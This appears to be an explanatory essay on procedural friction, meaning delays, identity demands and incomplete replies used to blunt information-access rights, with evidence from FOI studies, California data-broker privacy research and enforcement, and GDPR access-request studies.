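# Procedural Friction as a Way to Evade Accountability, and How AI Rules Could Resist It

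## What procedural friction is and how it differs from ordinary delay

Procedural friction means the steps, waits, limits or demands that make a right to information harder to use without openly refusing it. The right may belong to a person who wants to see the file a company keeps on them, a journalist requesting records from a ministry, or a regulator questioning a bank. Rules that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents or open their records to outside auditors create similar rights. In each case, the organization that must provide the information may be embarrassed by it.

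Suppose a driver asks a data company for everything it holds on her, and the law gives the company thirty days to answer. On day 28 the company asks for a scan of her passport, which pauses the deadline. She sends it. Two weeks later the company asks for a utility bill from an address she left four years ago. She finds one and sends that too. In the spring the company emails to ask whether she is still interested and gives her ten days to reply. The email lands in her spam folder, and the company closes the file without ever having refused her request or sent her any data.

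The company in this story had an accountability obligation to her, which is a legal duty to give information or access to a person, researcher, auditor or regulator. She is the requester and the company is the respondent. Respondents have four main tactics for weakening the effect of such a duty, though they can also use any of them in good faith. The simplest is delay, where the reply comes late or never. An identity demand requires requesters to prove who they are, where they live or that they qualify. A rate limit caps how much information the respondent releases, or the requester can retrieve, in a given time. For example, an agency that releases 500 pages a month from a file of 60,000 will take ten years to finish. In a partial answer, the respondent omits, redacts or makes unusable some of what it owed, such as by sending a spreadsheet as a blurred scan.

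Tolling means pausing a legal deadline, for example while the respondent waits for clarification. It lets a respondent use requests for information to prolong a delay. The driver's company had used 28 of its 30 days when it asked for her passport, and the days she then spent looking for papers didn't count toward the deadline. If the law sets no limit on the number of questions, a respondent can stretch 30 days over a year without missing the deadline.

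Many late replies come from a capacity shortfall, meaning too few staff or poor systems, and not from a wish to obstruct. The requester cannot tell from outside which is the cause, and the harm to her is the same. The remedy depends on the cause, though, because more staff will fix a shortfall, but a respondent that gains from silence can assign the new staff to other work. Some cases fall between the two, as when a respondent knows that its records office is too small and leaves it that way.

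### Sludge and administrative burden

Economists, lawyers and scholars of public administration have studied this friction for years, mostly in shops and welfare offices. The economist Richard Thaler named it "sludge". He had earlier popularized the "nudge", a design that steers people toward one choice while leaving the others open, and his *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) describes sludge as "nudging for evil". In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he gave its two marks: "Friction and bad intentions."

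Thaler's co-author on *Nudge*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, dropped the requirement of bad intentions. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2019) defines sludge as "excessive or unjustified frictions", which people may impose deliberately or without noticing. He thinks deliberate sludge is morally worse but warns that the unwitting kind can be particularly harmful. His definition removes the need to prove motive, which Thaler's requires, but applying it means judging how much friction is too much, and critics have found that hard to pin down. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, objects that Sunstein's later book on the subject includes sludge that makes people better off, and Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, calls the existing definitions vague and difficult to put into practice.

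The other line of research concerns administrative burden. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divided the burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The driver faced all three. She had to find out that the right existed and how to use it, produce the passport and the bill, and put up with being treated as a suspect by a company that already had a file on her. Their definition leaves open whether a burden is justified, whereas the dominant definition of red tape covers only rules without a legitimate purpose.

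Moynihan and colleagues' larger contribution is the idea of "hidden politics". Few people outside an agency understand its forms and waiting times, so an official who could not win an open vote to cut a program can shrink it by making it harder to enter, and can present the change as a technical fix. Not every burden starts that way. In their book *Administrative Burden* (2018), Herd and Moynihan trace burdens both to deliberate choice and to basic administrative capacity. They also consider it a choice to leave an old burden in place when circumstances have changed. IFPRI's *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access* describes a more innocent origin, in which officials extend a program to new groups and new paperwork comes with it.

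This research applies only partly to accountability obligations. *Experiences of administrative burden in context* (2025) notes that the evidence comes mostly from Western countries and from social policy. A welfare office may want to save money, but it seldom has anything to hide from the applicant. A respondent under an accountability obligation often has something to hide, and it usually designs the procedure others use to examine it. The welfare studies are therefore good evidence of how friction affects people, but weaker evidence of why a respondent imposes it.

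### Attrition

The main effect of procedural friction is attrition, the loss of valid requests because requesters give up or miss a step. These losses compound. If each step loses 15% of the people who reach it, about 38% finish a six-step process (0.85 to the sixth power) and about 20% finish a ten-step one. Someone who inspected a single step might reasonably call it mild, because 85% of people get through it.

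The calculation assumes that the same fraction of people drops out at every step. In practice, the people who get through the early steps are more persistent, so later steps may lose fewer of them, and one hard step can deter more people than several easy ones. In a rebate experiment by Tasoff and Letzler, which Sunstein recounts, participants had thirty days to claim money by mailing in a form. They put their chance of doing so at about 80%, but only 31% did. Clear reminders made no difference, and neither did telling people how few others had claimed. When the researchers removed the requirement to print and sign a certification page, the rate rose to about 54%. On those figures, the requirement had deterred more than four in ten of the people who would otherwise have claimed. The participants underestimated how much the process would deter them, and a well-meaning official who designs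 a form may also underestimate its effect.

Attrition can also carry over from one request to the next. *Many Will Persist* (Coyle, Molyneux and Haskell, 2025) studied journalists' willingness to keep filing public records requests. According to the University of Florida's summary, *FOI research winner* (2025), journalists fatigued by government secrecy are less likely to push for records. So an agency that wears out a reporter this year may receive fewer requests next year, which will improve its statistics. The loss is also uneven. In a survey of 330 people who request public records, *Tale of Two Requesters* (2025) found that journalists, academics, nonprofits and private individuals reported a lower likelihood of getting records than commercial requesters and lawyers did. These are self-reports, and the groups may ask for different things, but the pattern is what one would expect if friction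 favors people who are paid to deal with it.

### Good reasons for friction, and the trouble with proving bad ones

Some friction is justified. A company has to check identity before it releases a customer's file, because sending the file to an impostor is the kind of breach that privacy law exists to prevent. Rate limits keep servers running. Redactions protect third parties who appear in the records, and searching old paper files takes time and money even when everyone acts in good faith. Some requesters are abusive, and *Response, awareness and requester identity in FOI law* (Cicatiello, De Simone and colleagues, 2024) notes that freedom of information laws usually make an exception for vexatious requests. Sunstein's own list of justifications for friction includes privacy, security, collecting useful data and confirming that people qualify.

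Sunstein suggests comparing how many entitled people a check shuts out with how many unentitled people would get through without it. Severity matters too, since giving one file to a stalker may do more harm than inconveniencing a great many customers. But a respondent that has counted neither group has little basis for calling its check proportionate.

These good reasons also make intent hard to prove. A respondent accused of stalling can nearly always name a legitimate purpose or plead a shortage of staff, and it holds the papers that might contradict it. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that files many records requests, sued the U.S. Secret Service, the agency that protects the president, over long silences and alleged a practice of delay. The trial court dismissed the claim, but the appeals court reversed. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the trial court faulted the group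 for offering no fact to show that the delays came from a policy "rather than inevitable but unintended delay attributable to a lack of resources." Taken strictly, that standard would require an outsider to explain an agency's inner workings before the agency has disclosed anything about them.

Lawmakers can also base the rule on effects. California's privacy regulations do this for "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that subvert or impair a user's choice. Under the text in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*, a business's intent is a factor but "not determinative". Intent still matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, and three tests can help assess it.

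### Three tests for intent

The most direct evidence of purpose comes from inside the institution. In June 1940 Breckinridge Long, the US assistant secretary of state who supervised visas, wrote a memorandum on how to hold back immigrants, many of them refugees from Nazi Germany. Long wrote that consuls could "put every obstacle in the way" and use administrative devices to "postpone and postpone and postpone" the visas (DocsTeach, 1940). The case concerns entry to a country rather than information, but the mechanism is the same. A companion memorandum of the same date explains why obstacles were appealing. They required only advice to the consuls, while the department had no legal authority to suspend the German quota and would have needed legislation to suspend it indefinitely.

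Even a memorandum this blunt proves only what its author wanted, and someone still has to check what the staff did. Herd and Moynihan describe the memorandum as guiding the obstruction of visas. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Breckinridge Long* gives a more careful account, in which the State Department never put it into effect to halt all immigration, although very soon afterward the secretary of state told officials abroad to refuse a visa if they had any doubt about an applicant. The test can also miss many cases, because prudent officials do not write such things down, requesters seldom see the files of those who do, and a respondent that lets its records office decay never has to record a purpose.

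Researchers can detect selective delay from processing times, even if no one admits to it. If a records office is merely short of staff, similar requests should wait about equally long whoever sends them. The best evidence comes from Canada. In *Two Challenges in Administration of the Access to Information Act*, the political scientist Alasdair Roberts reports on 2,120 requests that one federal department completed between 1999 and 2001. Requests from the media and political parties took about three weeks longer, even after allowing for the size of the request and the type of information. A larger study of 25,806 requests found similar delays in six of eight institutions. In parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca, Roberts put the extra wait at the immigration department at 48 days for a journalist and 34 for a party, and at Foreign Affairs at 20 days for a journalist and 45 for a party.

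Roberts also identified where some of the time went. At the public works department, staff met weekly to pick out "interesting" requests, which routinely included those from journalists and opposition parties. The most sensitive requests then went to the communications branch for a media plan and to the minister's office for approval, which alone often took about 20 days.

But selective slowness does not always reflect an intent to defeat a request. *Do secret rules lead to delays?*, from the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, reports that an investigation of a complaint from the country's newspapers could not establish secret rules or government-wide discrimination against the media. It found that institutions which labeled requests "sensitive" or "amber light" tended to hold them for unacceptably long periods, and that academics and lawyers met the same delays. The Commissioner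 later told parliamentarians, in remarks on openparliament.ca, that members of parliament and lawyers had fared worse than the press. An official could answer that awkward records need more care, but later changes weaken that defense. After the Commissioner reported, the immigration department eliminated several of its review and approval stages, and another department confirmed that it released records whether or not the communications plan was ready. Officials may only want time to prepare a minister, though the requester waits just as long. The test also cannot detect friction when a respondent treats everyone equally badly.

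Procedural friction can also show in sudden speed once a penalty is near. A respondent that produces records soon after a lawsuit or a threatened fine had some ability to produce them before. This pattern was central to the Secret Service case. The agency acknowledged 17 of Judicial Watch's 19 requests and then "took no further action and stood mute", as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. DHS* (2018). Judicial Watch sued between three and eighteen months after the agency had received the requests. The D.C. Circuit (2018) noted in its appeal ruling that the agency released records four months later, much as it had on five earlier occasions when the group went to court. The court held that long delays from informal conduct can support a claim of an unlawful practice, according to Justia's summary, *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. DHS* (2018). It was ruling on whether the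 group had alleged enough to proceed, so it did not decide whether the Secret Service had stalled on purpose.

Experiments with lower stakes point the same way. Cicatiello and colleagues describe one in which 219 Arizona school districts received requests for the contracts of football coaches and superintendents. A threatening letter drew a response 77% of the time, compared with 50% for milder wording, and the responses came faster. *Study: Want better FOI results?* (Brechner Freedom of Information Project, 2025) reports that mentioning the records law in large requests to clerks raised the response rate from 23% to 48%. The wording of a request does not change how many staff an office has, so a lack of staff cannot fully explain why other requests went unanswered.

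A shortage of staff can still explain part of a delay, even when an office responds quickly to a threat. An overworked office with one lawsuit and two hundred ordinary requests will sensibly deal with the lawsuit first, and the other requests will wait longer. Its speed under threat proves only that it could answer that one request, not that it could have answered them all. Testing whether a respondent speeds up under threat also depends on a penalty that it takes seriously, and some penalties are easier to bear than compliance. Cicatiello and colleagues sent requests to 307 Italian municipalities and varied whether the sender cited the law or signed as a lawyer. Northern towns became more likely to reply to such senders, while southern towns became less likely to, which the researchers connect with corruption and weaker institutions. Italy has no working system for punishing a failure to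 answer, and an administrative court takes about two years to reach a first decision, so a town that preferred not to answer could expect to stay silent for some time.

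## Data brokers and privacy requests in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, lets residents find out what personal information a business holds on them, correct errors in it, have it deleted, opt out of its sale or sharing, and limit the use of sensitive details. The law also sets out most of the steps for making these requests, and the state publishes a list of the data brokers that have to comply. Researchers can therefore send a request to every company on the list and count the replies.

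California law defines a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. Most of those people have never heard of the brokers that hold their information. A Californian who wants to know which brokers have their information has to ask hundreds of companies one by one.

### Deadlines and identity rules

The rules call for more proof of identity where an impostor could do more harm.

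| Request | Deadline | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which categories of information a business holds | 45 calendar days, plus 45 more with notice | At least two matching data points |
| Learn the specific information it holds | 45 calendar days, plus 45 more with notice | At least three matching data points and a signed declaration |
| Delete the information | 45 calendar days, plus 45 more with notice | Verification, usually by matching several details |
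| Opt out of sale or sharing | 15 business days | None |

A data point is a detail, such as a birth date or phone number, that the requester supplies and the business compares with its own records. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rules also limit what a business can ask for. A business cannot make people open an account, demand a notarized statement without paying for the notary, or use the details they send for anything else.

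Matching works well for a shop that already knows its customer but badly for a broker, because the requester cannot know whether the broker has a file on her. She has to give her name, her address and perhaps her date of birth to a company that may have had none of them. One broker told the researcher that it "never had this information until receiving it in your email."

A person whose request goes unanswered generally cannot sue. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a 2018 bargain. Legislators passed the act themselves to keep a stricter version off the ballot, and they left out a general right to sue businesses. The main exception is for data breaches. Otherwise, people have to complain to the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) and hope that it takes up the case.

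### Silence and late replies

In late 2024, one member of van Kempen's team, a California resident, tried to send an access request to all 543 registered brokers. The researcher reached 454 after excluding duplicate listings and brokers whose websites or demands made a request impossible. Of these, 195 (43%) never answered, though 69 of them had confirmed that they received the request.

The true failure rate is probably higher. The count of 454 excludes 29 registered brokers that the team classed as non-compliant before any request got through, for instance because the website was down, emails bounced or the company had posted no privacy policy. It also excludes brokers that never registered. However, all the requests came from one person, and requests under a different name might have had different results.

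Late replies were rare by comparison. About 5% of the brokers answered after the 45-day deadline, and half of those that answered did so within six days. No broker asked for the extra 45 days that the law allows. A broker that ignores a request altogether doesn't need the extension, even though it would be a free and legal way to stall.

People ask brokers to delete their data or stop selling it far more often than they ask to see it. To test how brokers handle deletion and opt-out requests, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026) invented two Californians for *Let My Data Go*, a man in his thirties and a woman in her sixties. In the autumn of 2025 they sent 322 deletion requests in his name and 358 opt-out requests in hers. Brokers did not report the outcome of 70 percent of the deletion requests, although the regulations require them to.

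That figure is less certain than the 43%. Most of the requests went through web forms, and many brokers may have treated the confirmation page as their answer. That is enough if the broker deletes the data immediately and the page says so, but if the broker only logs the request, the requester never learns what happened. An outside observer can't tell the two cases apart. Some brokers may also have recognized that the people were invented and rejected their requests as fraudulent.

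For opt-outs, the law requires brokers to offer some way to confirm the result but not to reply directly, so the researchers list the 14% that gave no answer only as possible violations. Brokers answered 1.2% of the deletion requests late and 12% of the opt-outs, which have a much shorter deadline. A broker that answered an opt-out late may still have acted on it in time, though the researchers think this unlikely.

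A prompt reply can also be false, and this was hard to check in the studies. Most brokers that answered the access requests said they held nothing on the researcher. Only 22 disclosed anything, and five of those seem to have sent back details from the request itself. Some of the brokers that said they held nothing may have had lawful reasons, because the act excludes public records and lets a business limit its answer to the past 12 months. In 2.5% of the deletion cases, the broker falsely said it had deleted data about a person whose identity was invented for the request.

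### Forbidden checks and missing forms

The ban on identity checks for opt-outs is among the clearest rules in the act's regulations, but many brokers break it. In the 2025 opt-out test, van Kempen and colleagues found that 22% of brokers required a forbidden check and another 39% asked for more details than they seemed to need. Gueorguieva and colleagues inspected the request pages of 250 brokers and estimate that 37% of all registered brokers demand verification where the rules forbid it. Their figure is higher partly because it also covers requests to limit the use of sensitive information. The 22% figure is probably too low because it leaves out 82 brokers that asked for information van Kempen's team could not or would not invent, such as Social Security numbers or the tracking codes that websites store in a browser.

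A broker can legitimately ask for some details even for an opt-out, because it has to find the person's record before it can stop selling it. A name and an email address will often be enough for that. If the broker also makes the person click a link to show that the address is theirs, it is verifying the person, which is different from finding the record.

Identity checks are lawful for access requests, but some brokers in the 2025 access study asked for far more than ordinary details. Forty-five asked for sensitive items such as a Social Security number, a copy of an ID, a selfie or a signed statement. Six received the researcher's full Social Security number, and four of those brokers never replied. One form required a grocery-store loyalty number but accepted only text formatted as an email address. Strict checks did not guarantee careful handling either. A broker that had demanded seven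 details sent the researcher an insurance report that revealed seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driver's license number.

Some of the brokers that asked for more information were also more likely to complete the request. When the researcher emailed only a name and an email address, 36% of brokers completed it. When a broker wanted more information by email, 77% did, though there were only 30 brokers in this group. The difference may arise because a broker that asks a follow-up question has already read the email.

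Identity demands may still be harmful, because the researcher sent nearly everything the brokers asked for, and an ordinary person might have stopped at the selfie. The studies can't measure how many people would give up, because the people making the requests had a professional reason to finish. Even so, sending the access requests took one of them 10 hours. Two computer science students in their early to mid-twenties sent the opt-outs, which took 20 hours, and the deletions, which took 25.

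Many requests would fail before any identity check. Gueorguieva and colleagues sampled 250 of the 522 brokers on the 2025 registry, including companies that reported many requests, few or none. They estimate that 43% of brokers gave people no way to use at least one of their six rights. (The act counts learning what a business collects and learning what it sells as separate rights.) Brokers supported the best-known rights more often. About 92% offered a way to learn what they collect, 88% a way to delete it and 84% a way to opt out, so many of the gaps probably concerned the other rights.

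The researchers found at least one feature that added friction at 64% of brokers. The most common, at 43%, was making people enter the same details on separate forms. About a fifth used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to screen out bots, so a person who wants to reach every broker will encounter a hundred of them. The 64% figure shows how many brokers added friction but not how much each one added, since a broker with one CAPTCHA counts the same as the broker whose opt-out form presented eight in a row.

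Brokers must also publish how many requests of each of five kinds they received, granted and refused in the previous year, and how long they took to respond. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked the privacy policies of all 522 brokers before the July 2025 deadline and again 45 days after it. In the second check, only 9% met all the reporting duties, and 45% published no figures. The 9% excludes brokers that left out even one required figure, but even for the best-reported kinds of request, only 53% of brokers gave a number.

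The published figures were not much use either. Brokers also report figures to the state registry, and when the state released those for the same year, they exactly matched the figures on the brokers' websites for only 27 of 457 companies. In an earlier edition of the registry, CalPrivacy had replaced blanks with zeros, so a broker that reported nothing looked like one that had received no requests. Gueorguieva and colleagues partly blame the penalties. The state can fine a broker $200 a day for failing to register, but there is no fine for failing to post the figures.

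### The question of motive

In *Let My Data Go*, Van Kempen and colleagues draw no conclusion about why brokers failed to comply. They allow for "ignorance, negligence, or malfeasance", and the other evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Poor systems could explain much of it. Brokers that received fewer requests were about three times as likely to leave out one of the rights (55% against 18%), as one would expect of companies that rarely have to think about them. But missing forms would also reduce the number of requests, so the cause may run the other way. Brokers that published no figures had an average annual income of about $94 million, against $402 million for those that did, though the difference is not statistically significant. A company with $94 million a year can afford a working web form, although a few large firms may have pulled up that average.

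A forbidden identity check is harder to blame on a staff shortage, because someone had to build it and it makes more work for the broker. It could still come from excessive caution or ready-made software. In the access study, 59 brokers used forms from one supplier, OneTrust, and 77% of those forms made people confirm their email address, which is lawful for access requests. A company that reused the same form for opt-outs would break the rule without anyone deciding to. None of the studies had the internal documents or comparisons of treatment needed to distinguish carelessness from intent.

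### Fines without proof of intent

CalPrivacy can fine a company without answering that question. Between July 2023 and March 2024, Ford required people to confirm their identity before it would process a request to stop selling their data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ford Fined in California Privacy Agency Connected Car Probe* (2026). The company emailed them a link. If they did not click it, the request eventually expired unprocessed, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *CalPrivacy Continues Enforcement Momentum* (2026). The agency's order treated this as two violations, because Ford required a forbidden identity check and kept selling or sharing the data of people who had asked it to stop.

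According to Mondaq's *A Busy Week for CalPrivacy Regulators on the Opt Out Front*, the agency acknowledged that Ford "didn't intend" to make people verify their identities but said it would "pursue violations regardless of intent." Ford settled in early 2026 for $375,703 and agreed to simplify its opt-outs. CalPrivacy's *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026) adds that Ford responded to the investigation by processing the requests that lacked the verification click. Ford could therefore act on them without verification, which is good evidence that the step was unnecessary, though not that anyone meant it as an obstacle. The order to change the process probably matters more than the fine, which is tiny for a company of Ford's size.

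Three settlements came first, all in 2025. American Honda paid $632,500. The agency alleged that Honda demanded more information than it needed to process opt-outs and made it hard for people to have someone else act for them, according to Hudson Cook's *California Privacy Protection Agency Takes CCPA Enforcement Action Against Auto Maker*. The clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid $345,178, and Tractor Supply, a chain of rural supply stores, paid $1.35 million.

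In the Tractor Supply case, even the agency, with its investigative powers, had trouble getting information. It went to court to enforce a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, against the company, though a company can contest a subpoena in good faith. The act does not give ordinary requesters the option of asking a judge for help.

None of these companies is a data broker. CalPrivacy had brought more than a dozen actions against brokers, many for failing to register, but its first against a broker under the Consumer Privacy Act came only in August 2026, against LocateSmarter of Iowa. *ICYMI* (2026), from Governor Gavin Newsom's office, reports that the company registered late and allegedly demanded the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out. If the 37% estimate is right, about 190 brokers were running some kind of forbidden check in 2025,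 so a single case is a small response.

The agency seems to think friction should be addressed through rules as well as prosecutions. CalPrivacy's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for November lists early work on a regulation about "Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights". In *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), CalPrivacy also warns brokers that the law penalizes honest mistakes and deliberate misstatements alike, at $200 for each day the error stays in the registry.

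### One request to every broker

Fining companies one at a time leaves hundreds of separate forms in place. The Delete Act of 2023 lets residents bypass those forms for deletions and opt-outs by using a state website called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP. A resident enters her details once, the state confirms that she lives in California, and the platform passes her request to every registered broker. DROP opened on 1 January 2026. Since 1 August, according to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*, brokers have had to log in at least once every 45 days to collect and process waiting requests.

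The design prevents most of the tactics that brokers had used to obstruct requests. A broker cannot demand a selfie or bury a form, because the request no longer passes through its website. It also cannot ignore a request, because it must enter one of four codes for each: deleted, opted out of sale, exempt, or not found. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that if the details fit several people, the broker may keep the records but must stop selling them. A failed identity check no longer ends the request, because a broker that cannot verify a deletion request must treat it as an opt-out, according to the compliance company Clym.

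The penalties are also much larger. *DROP Is Now Live*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, puts the fine at $200 per day for each unprocessed deletion request. The firm counted 345,000 sign-ups at the time. If a broker held data on all of those people and ignored their requests for 30 days, its theoretical liability would be about $2.07 billion, more than 5,000 times what Ford paid. A regulator is unlikely to collect that much, but ignoring requests is no longer obviously the cheapest option.

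A person can still wait three months for a result, because a broker may take 45 days to collect a request and another 45 to act on it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* describes a newly passed law that shortens the cycle to 30 days. It also describes a letter in which the industry asked for limited enforcement in the first year.

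DROP is also limited to current California residents and registered brokers, and it does not cover the right to know. A Californian can now ask hundreds of brokers to delete her file with one request, but to see what is in the file she still has to write to each broker, through the processes that left 43% of access requests unanswered.

Smalley reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) that more than 600,000 Californians had used DROP by 24 November 2026, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. The registry grew from 535 brokers in the autumn of 2025 to more than 660 a year later.

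But Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a privacy-app company's blog, points out that the deletion count adds up the codes brokers enter about their own conduct. A broker can accurately enter "deleted" while keeping exempt information, information it collected directly from the person, and backup copies. Some entries may also be false, since some brokers had already claimed to delete the data of the man van Kempen invented.

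The figures are also hard to reconcile with the access study. In October 2026 CalPrivacy said that more than 150 brokers had reported deleting the typical user's information, but in 2024 only 22 of 454 brokers disclosed any information to the researcher who asked for it. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because access requests exclude some older and public information and require several matching details, whereas a single matching identifier can be enough under DROP. The researcher may also not be typical. Even so, the gap is large enough that brokers probably held much more in 2024 than they disclosed, unless many are now reporting deletions they have not made.

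No independent results have settled which it is. In mid-November 2026, Van Kempen and colleagues considered the platform's effectiveness still unknown because the first full cycle of collecting and processing had only just ended. Journalists were recruiting volunteers for their own test before processing began, according to The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026). Compulsory outside audits start in January 2028 and recur every three years. CalPrivacy began formal rulemaking for these audits on 13 November 2026, and Tobin suggests that the rules should require auditors to sample "deleted" codes and check what the broker still holds.

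## Requests for personal data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, lets people see the personal data that almost any organization holds on them. It covers employers, hospitals, shops and town halls as well as data brokers. A person who gets no proper answer can complain to a national data protection authority. She can also go to court herself and claim compensation for any harm, which most Californians in that position cannot do.

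European organizations seem more likely to answer access requests than California's data brokers. *Amplifying Privacy* (Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier, 2021) lists three studies from the late 2010s, including its own, in which 74% to 83% of organizations replied. In California, 57% of the brokers that van Kempen's team reached replied. Many of the European organizations were dealing with their own customers, which may explain much of the gap. In Europe, incomplete replies have been a larger problem than unanswered requests.

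### Deadlines, identity checks and refusals

Article 15 of the GDPR requires a respondent to confirm whether it holds data about the requester and, if so, to give her a copy. The respondent must also explain why it uses the data, where it got them, who has received them and how long it expects to keep them.

Article 12 requires the answer to be free, easy to understand and given within one month. The respondent can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month.

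Under the GDPR, a respondent may ask for proof of identity only when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. The respondent judges how much doubt is reasonable, whereas California's rules ban identity checks for opt-outs. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, lets the respondent pause the deadline while it waits for proof, provided it asked without undue delay. A company that waited until day 28 to ask for a passport would have trouble meeting that condition.

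The respondent can charge a fee or refuse if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it has to prove that the request meets that description. If the respondent refuses, it must tell the requester why and how she can challenge the decision.

### What the replies left out

In 2013, under the weaker law that preceded the GDPR, Clive Norris and colleagues tested access rights in ten European countries. Asghari and colleagues recount that the researchers could not work out whom to ask in about a fifth of cases, and that fewer than half of the requests they did send produced an adequate answer. Norris's team described six "discourses of denial", tactics by which organizations obstructed access "wittingly or unwittingly", so the term does not imply intent even though it sounds like an accusation.

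In a later study, also from before the GDPR, René Mahieu and colleagues approached 106 organizations. About 80% eventually replied, but only half of those met the deadline and a third needed a reminder. Most replies were incomplete.

The GDPR brought much larger fines, and the biggest companies built tools that let users download their data. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) assesses how well these work by examining the replies that seven major services sent to two long-time users in November 2023. Nearly all the services had a satisfactory request process, but none met every requirement for the reply.

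| Service | Gaps in the reply | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Older records missing in 2018 appeared in 2023 | One reply had 15,906 files in 212 folders, with no main page |
| Apple | Older records missing in 2018 appeared in 2023; nothing on data shared with others | Suited to software, very hard for people |
| Facebook | Some kinds of data named in the privacy policy did not appear | Web pages laid out like the site |
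| Google | No specific gap reported | An index page with short explanations |
| LinkedIn | No specific gap reported | Plain data tables with no guide |
| Microsoft | No account or email data | A single data table |
| WhatsApp | No battery level or signal strength, though the policy lists both | Six web pages and an index |

Microsoft's process was the worst. The request form was hard to find, and login codes sent by email never arrived, so the two users obtained only one reply between them. That reply listed apps and dates of use but contained nothing about the user's account. Anyone who wanted data from Skype, OneDrive, Teams or Microsoft 365 had to make a separate request for each.

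Amazon, by contrast, sent so many files that a person without technical skills might never find the ones that mattered. One of these recorded the user's reading habits, including reading speed. Another was a location log with around 20 entries a day for someone who seldom used the app. Apple masked some of the users' own details, including email addresses and phone numbers. Masking may protect users if someone else gets hold of their download, but it also makes it harder for them to check whether their details are correct.

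Two people are too few to represent hundreds of millions of users. Both were researchers examining their own data, and they probably understood the files better than most recipients would. The study is therefore better evidence of what the replies lacked than of how often ordinary people fail to understand them.

### How comparison exposes omissions

A requester can seldom tell what is missing from a single reply, because she does not know what the company holds. Suppose two customers of the same bank request their files and compare them, and only one file includes a page of internal credit scores. Either the bank never scored the other customer or it left her scores out, and she now knows to ask about them. With fifty replies, a researcher can check whether the missing page depends on the type of account, the branch or how the customer sent the request. Replies from rival banks help too,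 since firms in the same business tend to keep similar records.

In Germany's OpenSCHUFA campaign, volunteers asked SCHUFA, the country's leading credit scoring agency, for their files and pooled the answers. According to Asghari and colleagues, the campaign helped show that the agency was breaking the GDPR's access rules. But the project received completed answers for only 4,000 of 30,000 requests. Some of the other 26,000 people may have received their files and chosen not to share them, so these figures may overstate attrition.

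Asghari's team tried to reduce such losses by having participants delegate their requests to a researcher, who wrote the letters, sent the reminders and argued with the companies. In a 2018 pilot with 116 organizations, each request took a participant about 20 minutes, compared with an hour or more in two earlier studies. The researcher spent another hour and a half on each request. Delegation moved the work to someone who was more willing to do it and could ask every company the same question in the same words.

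Comparing one company's replies over time can reveal even more. Pöhn and Gruschka compared the 2023 downloads with ones from November 2018. Amazon's 2023 download included 44 new files with old content, such as digital orders from 2012 and viewing history from 2014. Apple's new folders held records from as far back as 2011. Unless the companies acquired these records after 2018, they had them when they answered the first request and did not hand them over. The researchers conclude that both companies' earlier replies were incomplete.

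This proves that the companies omitted records, but it is little evidence of why. In 2018 they were building download tools for a new law, and they may have failed to connect every database. A company determined to hide the records would also have had little reason to release them five years later. Privacy policies are a weaker check for omissions because they list what a company may collect, and the company may hold no such data on a particular user. WhatsApp's policy, for example, lists battery levels among the data it collects.

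### Two long disputes over completeness

Facebook's omissions were more deliberate. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked for his data in 2011 and then published instructions for others, which led to more than 40,000 requests. Mahieu's *The Ominous Omnibus* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes how Facebook repeatedly refused to give Schrems all his data. The company called his request excessive and argued that its download tool already supplied whatever was "relevant" to users. Austria's Supreme Court rejected the argument. If the court had accepted it, a company could have met its obligation by disclosing only the data it chose to put in its tool.

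Schrems later founded noyb, a group in Vienna that brings privacy cases. In January 2019, noyb complained that Spotify had given a user incomplete data and had not properly explained where the data came from or who received it. Austria's data protection authority passed the complaint to its counterpart in Sweden, where Spotify has its headquarters. After more than three years without a decision, noyb took the Swedish authority to court for inaction.

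The Swedish data protection authority fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million, in June 2023. It found that Spotify had answered requests only partially, handing over personal data without explaining clearly enough how it was used. Spotify disagreed and said it would appeal. The user who complained had been entitled to an answer within one month, but the decision took 53 months, and the regulator was responsible for much of that delay.

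### The danger of answering an impostor

Organizations have good reasons to be careful with these requests, the most serious being that the requester may be an impostor. In 2019 James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, tested this risk by posing as his fiancée, Casey Knerr, with her permission. *GDPArrrrr*, their paper on the test, reports that he wrote to about 150 organizations in her name, using details that a stranger could have found or guessed. Of the 83 that held data on her, 24% sent it without properly checking who was asking. One reply contained her Social Security number. Another 16% asked for easily forged identification, while 39% required a stronger form.

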